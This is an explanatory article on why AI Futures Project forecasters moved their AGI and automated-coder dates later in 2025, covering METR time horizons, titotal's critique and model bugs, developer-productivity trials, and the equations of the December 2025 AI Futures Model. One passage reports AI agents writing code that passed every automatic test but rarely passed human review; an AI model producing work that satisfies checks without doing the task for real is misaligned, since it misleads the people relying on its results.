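# The move to longer AI timelines in late 2025

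## The forecasts of April 2025 and the errors found in them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost every mental task people can. Some of the most widely read timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, follows by early 2028.

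In the second half of 2025, two of the group's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, moved their predicted dates for AGI later. Much of the debate over these changes took place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The group also posted the technical forecast behind the story on the Alignment Forum, titled *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*.

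### How METR measures a time horizon

The forecast starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published on 19 March 2025, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete with a stated reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human.

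People do the tasks first. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of METR's paper, used 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on them. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

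p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each AI has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. It was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published.

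The horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, so a stricter standard delays the date at which models reach a given horizon but barely changes the growth rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that in 14 months AIs will do at 80% reliability the tasks they now do at 50%.

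Because horizons double this fast, an error in their level also changes the forecast fairly little. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast would shift by 3.3 doublings, or about two years. An error in the growth rate matters much more. When METR fitted the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, the predicted date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier. It is also unclear how well the tasks represent real work. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's code, so an AI's horizon depends a good deal on which people are timed.

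### Modes and medians

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take decades, so the distribution has a long tail of later dates, and the median is later than the mode.

In April 2025 the authors' modal year was 2027, and the story follows it. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 when the project began, but by April it was 2028. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story for a general audience, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". The authors said much the same in the website's first footnote from the start, as a quotation in the LessWrong discussion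 *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* confirms. But a footnote could do little to correct the impression given by a year in the title, and in November 2025 the authors put a plainer note on the front page.

The technical forecast is for the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC), a narrower target than AGI. An SC is an AI that does the work of an AI company's coders as well as the best of them, much faster and in many copies. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

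Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, had a median of 2030 for SC and 2031 for AGI. In the story, SC arrives in March 2027. His two models gave August 2027 and December 2028 for SC. There were therefore already three kinds of date for SC, which were when it happens in the story, when a model predicts it, and when a forecaster expects it. Later arguments often compared one kind with another.

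### The two variants of the April model

"Time horizon extension", the simpler variant, extends METR's trend from a 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability until the horizon is long enough for SC. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Nobody knows how long a horizon SC requires. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, guessed a month and a half of working time. Lifland guessed ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months was about right for real work, but that an AI would need a far longer horizon on METR's tidier tasks before it could do such work. The forecast then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they have released.

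"Benchmarks and gaps" starts instead with a guess at when AIs will score about as well as the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and the job. Lifland's median guesses included 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for gaps that nobody had thought of. These are months of progress at the pace of 2024. In both variants, AI speeds up AI research as it improves, so the same progress takes less calendar time. Lifland gave this variant more weight because its gaps are explicit rather than included in one very long required horizon.

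Each simulation repeatedly draws these quantities from probability distributions. The table gives the resulting medians for SC, with 80% intervals. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, took part.

| Forecast of SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
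| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row shows the forecasters' views after they adjusted the models by judgement. Lifland's forecast was later than those of both his models because he put some weight on the model "being confused" or missing factors, as he recalled in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

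### Exponential and superexponential growth

The forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. Growth is exponential if it does and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the difference soon becomes enormous.

If the first doubling of the horizon takes 5 months and each later one is 15% shorter, the doublings take 5 months, then 4.25, then 3.6, and so on. These times form a geometric series that sums to 5/0.15 months, or about 33, at which point the horizon is infinite. With a steady doubling time of 5 months, the horizon would double fewer than seven times in the same 33 months. It would grow roughly a hundredfold, from 15 minutes to about 25 hours, for example.

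Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.10 = 45 months, around the end of 2028, even without including any help from AI in research.

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues for such a curve on the grounds that people handle long projects with a handful of general skills, such as planning, splitting up the work and regrouping when something fails. Once an AI has those skills, going from one year to two should take less new learning than going from one minute to two. Another argument rests on the definition of a horizon. An AI that can do everything expert humans can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon,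 and a steady exponential never reaches one. That argument is sound, but it does not settle when the curve begins to bend, which could be well after the range that matters for SC.

### titotal's critique and the replies

Lifland began correcting the model in May 2025, based on suggestions from Peter Johnson, an outside critic. The biggest change was to account better for diminishing returns in software research. The median date for a superhuman coder (SC) moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon variant, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps variant.

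On 19 June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, after going through both the code and the write-up. Much of the critique concerns the choice of curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's data. Both fitted the past data about equally well, but the group's type of curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months by then. Eleven data points are too few to show which curve is right, so the group had to justify its choice by argument, and titotal found its arguments weak.

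titotal also noticed that the date of the infinite horizon does not depend on where the horizon starts. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the date is T/(1 − d), and the starting horizon appears nowhere in it. A Reddit user had changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the likeliest arrival date was still in 2026.

The code also had errors. The model uses a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress. In Lifland's version it rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at SC. He had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, so that halfway along the multiplier would be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, so simulated research sped up much too early. When titotal ran the model backwards, the multiplier for earlier years fell below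 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. titotal also objected that a graph the group had been sharing did not come from the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in a comment soon afterwards. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes, and said the critique did not move their overall median much. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it might. Their full answer, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, did not appear until December 2025, shortly before the group released a new model. It reported that the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, together with a few small fixes by the group, moved the SC median of the time horizon variant from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the interpolation bug alone moved the median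 by nine months, and the May changes had already accounted for 18 months of the 27-month shift.

The authors largely defended their choice of curve. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that they had argued their case poorly, but they now thought 45% was too little weight for superexponential growth. They also objected to changing the starting horizon on its own. They said doubling gets easier as AIs become more capable, so an AI with a far shorter horizon would also have a longer doubling time, and the whole curve would shift to a later date.

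This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends on d, which is close to a guess. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard doublings are at different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the simple formula gives 64 months for the first value and 15 for the second. He did not treat these estimates as strong evidence, and kept a value near the upper end partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

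titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of such a model. The authors answered that people must act on some view of AGI's arrival anyway, for example when deciding whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, but it supports taking early dates seriously and not planning around a particular year. The median moved by more than two years without any news about AI, only because outsiders had checked the work.

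### The developer trial and Lifland's move to 2033

In July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported a randomised trial that METR had run between February and June. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

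The result matters for the forecasts because the April model assumes that AI already speeds up research a little and will soon speed it up a lot. It also showed that developers can report being faster when they are actually slower, and such reports are a common argument for short timelines. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds a likely reason why AI could have long horizons and still slow developers down. METR scores its horizon tasks automatically. On a small set of the trial's tasks, an AI agent often wrote code that passed every automatic test, but the code very rarely passed a human review.

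Still, this was a small trial of early-2025 tools, on large projects that the developers knew very well, and the confidence interval for the extra time taken ran from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers. Developers returning from the first experiment were now about 18% faster with AI and newcomers about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

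In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project lists two reasons: the corrections to the model and "downlift", a slowdown from AI tools where forecasters had expected a speedup, or "uplift". The corrections have held up better, because METR measured the slowdown with the tools available that spring, and within months its own data pointed to a speedup.

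## August to November 2025: new models and the first later dates

### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's revised forecast

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR measured its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The 80% horizon rose only from about 20 minutes to 25. Both results were records, but some forecasters had been waiting to see whether GPT-5 would bring a much bigger jump. Shortly before the release, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had predicted a 50% horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes. He had also said that a horizon above six hours would be a sign of unusually fast progress.

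On 20 August, Greenblatt explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) how the year's results had changed his forecast. He had thought it plausible that the best AI would have an eight-hour horizon by then, mainly because AI companies had spent little computing power on reinforcement learning (RL) and could quickly spend much more. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The companies were also attempting larger runs of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. By August they had done both, and no great jump had followed. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, or about ten months of progress at the rate Greenblatt now expected.

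Progress had still been faster than before. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. A forecast already includes the progress the forecaster expects, so it can move later even when progress speeds up, if the speedup is smaller than expected. Greenblatt's early dates depended partly on the chance that 2025 would be exceptional, and they became less likely when progress that year was good but not exceptional.

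At the start of 2025 he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, but he now gave 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. The steady growth of 2025 had made him more confident that progress was not about to level off, which offset some of the disappointment.

A month of work is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 80% horizon, so reaching it would take 8.6 doublings. At the roughly 170 days per doubling that Greenblatt expected, AIs would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, in 2029. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he thought AIs would probably need more than another year to automate research engineering, and three to 18 months after that to automate the rest of AI research. He concluded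 that full automation before 2028 would now mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

Kokotajlo recommended the post and said that he "directionally" agreed with it. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April to about the end of 2029. He remained more optimistic than Greenblatt about superexponential growth, giving about a 35% chance that it would make doublings twice as fast, on average, before AIs could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%.

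Greenblatt accepted that general skills would eventually make each doubling easier, but he expected this to happen late. He argued that people need new skills to go from a day's or a week's work to a project of several months, but not to go from several months to several years. He expected AIs to reach the point where they need no new skills at even longer tasks than people do. A steady exponential also fitted the data well. This disagreement was hard to settle in 2025 because METR's tasks were far too short to show what happens at a horizon of months.

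### The November results and "around 2030"

On 19 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The 50% estimate fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time.

METR also checked whether it had underestimated the model. When it removed seven tasks it had found faulty, the 50% horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the growth between the two models did not change. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the wide intervals suggest.

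The result did not suggest that AI research would soon be automated. METR's deliberately high projection for the following six months gave a 50% horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. METR thought AIs at that level were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold, because engineers would still have to review and correct much of the code.

Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, posted the new result on X as a data point for a graph that the AI 2027 authors had been sharing. The graph had an exponential line and a steeper superexponential curve meant to represent the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025), which reproduces the exchange, places the result substantially above the line and well below the curve. Kokotajlo replied that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He wrote that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when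 they published and were now a bit longer still. His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland moved his median for AGI to 2035 in the same month, after seeing early results from a new forecasting model that the group was building.

These changes revived a dispute over the scenario's title. One reader on LessWrong warned that people who knew only the title would think the authors were changing their prediction after the fact, and suggested a new name. Kokotajlo shared the worry but was reluctant to rename the scenario, because he thought doing so would have large drawbacks as a way to publicise something the authors had said from the start. The authors were instead planning a second large scenario, set around 2032, to represent Lifland's view.

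Another critic thought the title had traded credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo answered that the authors would probably have changed it if this critic had objected before publication. They had held a survey to choose the name, and his first two choices also contained the year. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

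### The misdrawn graph

Albanie compared the new model to a curve that was wrong, as titotal had pointed out in June. In August, when a reader compared GPT-5 with the same curve, Lifland apologised and said the curve was a simplified version of the original model. The curve reached an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, eight times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later measured the error. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the drawn curve, so progress that the curve showed taking eight months took about twelve. But the horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory among those from the actual April model that matched the scenario's speed. On this measure, the apparent shortfall came from the way the curve was drawn, not from slow progress.

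The corrected comparison is not strong evidence for the scenario either, because a superexponential curve looks much like an ordinary exponential at first. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the April forecast, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then after eight months the curve is only about 6% above one that keeps doubling every 4.5 months. METR's interval for the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 9 to 80 minutes, so measurements were too imprecise to show which curve AI progress was following.

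### The SWE-bench shortfall

AI 2027's prediction for SWE-bench Verified did not depend on the graph, and it was clearly too high. In this benchmark, an AI has to solve real problems from open-source software projects by changing the code so that it passes the project's tests. AI 2027 predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the closest result was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that participants in a separate forecasting survey were also too optimistic. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

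People disagreed about how much delay this implied. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, put it at weeks rather than months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, the AI 2027 scenario had predicted 65% by August, and an agent running on GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October.

Commenters found this too generous. The 82% came from a method that makes many attempts in parallel and uses another model to pick the best, which can cost far more than a single attempt. The OSWorld score came from a revised version of the test, although the post's author replied that the revision had raised some models' scores and lowered others. One commenter calculated that, even counting the parallel attempts, SWE-bench scores had risen by about two percentage points a month, while the scenario implied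 three points a month. At that rate, the progress predicted for two years would take three years.

A delay of that size would be enough to move a date from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. But applying the delay on one benchmark to the whole forecast is risky, because the scenario's later dates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and a SWE-bench score is poor evidence about that.

### Greenblatt's case against early 2027

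Some AI companies had forecasts at least as early as the scenario's. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In November Greenblatt gave this prediction about a 6% chance of coming true in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He noted that Anthropic had used weaker words elsewhere, such as "could emerge", and assumed it meant a probability of about 50%.

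To make the prediction testable before 2027, he worked out the milestones that would have to come first. He judged that the world was about four months behind the AI 2027 scenario and compressed the rest of the scenario into 60% of its original length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. On this schedule, AIs would usually succeed at day-long engineering tasks inside an AI company by March 2026 and at two-week tasks by June. By December 2026 they would be able to do all of the company's research engineering.

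METR's trend implied much slower progress. Greenblatt extrapolated it to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026. He thought horizons on real work inside AI companies were about half as long as on METR's tasks. He therefore expected December 2026 to look roughly as March 2026 would on Anthropic's supposed schedule.

One reply is that AI will speed up AI research and so break the trend. Greenblatt agreed that this would happen eventually, but not soon enough. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress depends on more than engineering. To come soon enough, superexponential growth would have to take full effect within the next two doublings. Breakthroughs large enough to change the trend seemed to come about once a decade.

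He had more sympathy for the argument that the trend was a weak guide. AIs had barely been able to work as software agents a year and a half earlier, so most of the data came from models that could hardly do the job. This made him less certain, though he still thought early 2027 unlikely. He said he would move his median for the full automation of AI research to around mid-2029 if, by June 2026, AI made research engineers about three times as fast and usually completed tasks of several weeks.

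OpenAI had announced an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028, and Greenblatt thought that most of his arguments applied to that date too. Results in 2026 later led the AI 2027 team to move its forecasts earlier again.

### Whether the speed-up was temporary

Much of the disagreement was about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. In August, Redwood Research had pointed out that the data for 2025 were consistent with a single jump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical rate.

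RL could explain such a jump, because companies began to scale it up from a very low base. When RL uses 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL uses half of the compute, a tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. The early gains therefore take little extra compute, but similar gains soon take a great deal. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), and Kokotajlo held a version of it.

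Ord also argued that much of the gain from RL comes from teaching models to reason at greater length before they answer. This requires more inference, the computation used to run a trained model, which adds to the cost of each use. Lifland replied that no feasible amount of inference would allow an old model to match a new one on long tasks, so the newer models must also have improved in some other way. METR's tests are consistent with this. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. However, Lifland's reply does not answer the argument about training costs, because RL could improve models in ways that inference cannot and still become too expensive to scale at the same pace.

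The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a different objection to relying on RL. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they were not. This is a reasonable argument against AGI arriving soon, but a weaker one against forecasts of automated coding. Code is easy to check automatically, so an AI might learn enough from practice environments to do most of a programmer's work without learning as people do.

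Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November, provided the first substantial evidence that the speed-up was not temporary. METR put its 50% horizon at about five hours, more than twice that of GPT-5 three and a half months earlier. If growth had returned to a doubling time of 210 days after GPT-5, the best horizon would have been about 3 hours 15 minutes. Kokotajlo had given his "around 2030" forecast a few days before the release. But one result could not establish a new trend, and METR was running short of tasks hard enough to measure such models. METR acknowledged that autumn that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. It was already building longer ones.

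## December 2025: the AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose early results had moved Lifland's median to 2035. It replaces both variants of the April forecast and also covers takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which the group had forecast separately in April. The group based some of the model's numbers on data and calls the rest intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and proposes an alternative with 8.

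Before building the AI Futures Model, its developers considered simpler methods. One was to extrapolate the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Another was to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used this method and arrived at a median of 2050. The developers gave some weight to revenue but based the model on METR's time horizons, which they considered better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

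The main milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder (SC) to the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Using 5% of the company's computing power, an AC only has to match what the human coders could do without AI. It does not need an SC's thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers, so it is easier to reach and should have an earlier date.

### From time horizons to automated coding

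The model extends METR's trend, but it plots horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains on ten times as many chips, using methods that need a tenth of the computation for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that AI companies cannot keep adding chips and researchers at the current rate into the 2030s, and a trend plotted against calendar time would not reflect the slowdown.

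In the model, each doubling of the horizon requires a fixed multiple of the growth in effective compute that the previous doubling required. If the multiple is below 1, the trend is superexponential. Lifland put the probability of a multiple below 1 at 90%, up from 45% in April, but this includes values such as 0.99, at which the trend stays close to exponential until AC.

Kokotajlo had a toy model to explain why the horizon should eventually become infinite. Suppose that people and AIs both do better on a task the longer they work on it. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but it gains less from each extra hour. People catch up after a time

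t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

Here a₀ and h₀ are the starting levels of the AI and the human, a and h are their gains per hour, and t is the AI's horizon. As a approaches h, the denominator shrinks to zero and the horizon becomes infinite, even though the AI's abilities are still finite. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple, since people and AIs both eventually stop improving at a task, but he said the conclusion also held for curves that level off. The toy model gives a clear reason to expect a superexponential trend at some point, but it does not predict when a will catch up with h.

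The forecasters also had to guess the time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. Lifland estimated 125 years of human work, compared with ten years for a superhuman coder (SC) in April. Kokotajlo thought this was far more than necessary and used a lower figure. Going from ten years to 125 takes 3.6 doublings, which pass quickly if the horizon is already growing steeply but take a year or more if it is not.

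The model uses horizons only to find the AC level, the effective compute at which AI reaches the required horizon and automates all coding. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match the authors' estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding and reach 100% at the AC level. Because a curve of this kind never quite reaches its ceiling, the authors set the ceiling at 105%, which METR considers somewhat arbitrary.

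### From coding to better AI

The rest of the model works out how much faster research goes as AI takes over more of the coding. Coding consists of many tasks, and the labour on task i, written Gᵢ, is the sum of human and AI labour. Total coding labour L is

L = (∫ Gᵢ^(−2) di)^(−1/2)

The integral averages over all tasks. Because of the negative exponent, the tasks that get the least labour have the most influence on the total, so great speed at some tasks only partly makes up for slowness at others. Suppose AI does half of the tasks almost instantly and the human coders all move to the other half. Each remaining task then gets twice as much human labour, and L rises by a factor of (½ × 2^(−2))^(−1/2), or about 2.8. The model then takes roughly the square root of L, which reduces this factor to about 1.7, because adding coders in parallel helps less than making each coder faster.

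Coders also need chips on which to run their experiments. The model combines the two into experiment throughput, X:

X = (α × K^q + (1 − α) × (√L)^q)^(1/q)

K is the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.65, so using ten times as many chips multiplies K by about 4.5. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and q is about −0.155. Since q is negative, the second term shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and X approaches a ceiling of α^(1/q) × K. Even an unlimited supply of coders would still have to wait for experiments to run. Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by about 15 times in the model, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200. He had rejected a simpler formula because it would allow infinite progress with infinite compute and a fixed staff.

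The quality of the experiments matters as well as their number. Research taste, T, is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Research effort, R, is taste multiplied by throughput:

R = T × X

The model treats taste among human researchers as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI taste moves up the same scale, and AIs replace the researchers they surpass. The company's overall taste is an average, so it improves slowly while AIs replace only the weakest researchers and much faster once they surpass the best.

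Research effort then improves the efficiency of the software, S:

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

This β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and is unrelated to the slope in METR's success curve. The equation implies that a company's accumulated effort, its "research stock", is proportional to S^β. With Lifland's median value of 0.315, making software ten times as efficient requires about twice the research stock (10^0.315 ≈ 2.07). If effort stayed constant, each tenfold gain would take about twice as long as the one before.

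The last equation closes the loop:

E = C × S

E is effective compute and C is training compute. When E rises, AI can do more of the coding and has better research taste, so R rises, S grows faster, and E rises again. Companies also keep buying more chips, which raises C and K directly.

### Where the five years came from

With every parameter set to Lifland's median estimate, a single run of the time horizon variant of the April model gave January 2027 for SC, and a single run of the new model gave December 2031. These dates differ from the medians of many simulations (August 2027 for the April variant) because median inputs need not produce the median result.

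| Change from the April model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | about 1 year later |
| Less speedup from AI research automation before SC | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute included as an input | about 1 year later |

Most of the two years for research automation come from correcting an error about diminishing returns. In the April model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. In the new model, the growth rate doubles at first, then falls back as further improvements become harder. On AXRP, Lifland explained the mistake by saying that even an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would make very little progress if software were already close to the limits of efficiency.

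The April model also overstated how much AI would speed up research before SC. The interpolation bug that titotal found caused about half of the overstatement, and an optimistic choice of method caused the rest. The five-year shift therefore overlaps with the 27 months of corrections that the group had already reported for the April model, and adding the two would count some errors twice.

New measurements played a much smaller part. Of the year attributed to parameter estimates, 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the April model's median parameters had implied. Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability did not affect this figure, which used only 80% horizons. The comparison that found progress slightly ahead of the April model used only trajectories as fast as the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its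 authors' views more than new evidence about AI had.

The size of the shift also depends on which version of the April model is the baseline. With exponential growth in horizons, that model gave September 2028, only three and a quarter years before the new date of December 2031. The authors therefore described the change as three to five years. The five-year figure compares like with like, because it starts from the April version with superexponential growth, and the new model's median parameters also give superexponential growth.

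### Whether better taste leads to runaway growth

After AI automates coding, the speed of takeoff depends mainly on research taste. More coding labour helps less and less because throughput has a ceiling, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. The AI Futures Model considers a case in which only taste keeps improving, with no new chips and no further gains in coding.

Lifland explained the answer in terms of β and a second number, m. When software becomes ten times as efficient, AI taste improves by a factor of 10^m, and so does research effort. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, and growth accelerates. The AI Futures Model calls this a taste-only singularity.

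They summarise it with a ratio, b, which compares the time for each doubling of uplift with the time for the doubling before. Uplift here is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. For uplift to double, S has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m), which changes its growth rate by a factor of 2^((m − β)/m). The next doubling therefore takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long. If b is below 1, the doublings get faster and faster. In the April model b was about 0.7. In the new model the median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so b is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

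Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in uplift, take 3.2 times as long as the first doubling when b is 0.7, and 26 times as long when b is 1.2. Research taste alone therefore does not produce runaway growth in the median case, but it does in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the growth is at least as explosive as in the April model.

Most of this change comes from a lower estimate of how fast AIs' research taste improves. In April the group worked backwards from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from SC to the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. For the new model it surveyed people about the gap between median and top researchers, then looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the range of human ability in other areas. This method is better, but it assumes that AIs will improve at research taste about as fast as they did at quite different skills.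 Lifland said on AXRP that essentially nobody had published measurements of how AI research taste improves, and he thought it was becoming possible to test how well AIs predict the results of experiments.

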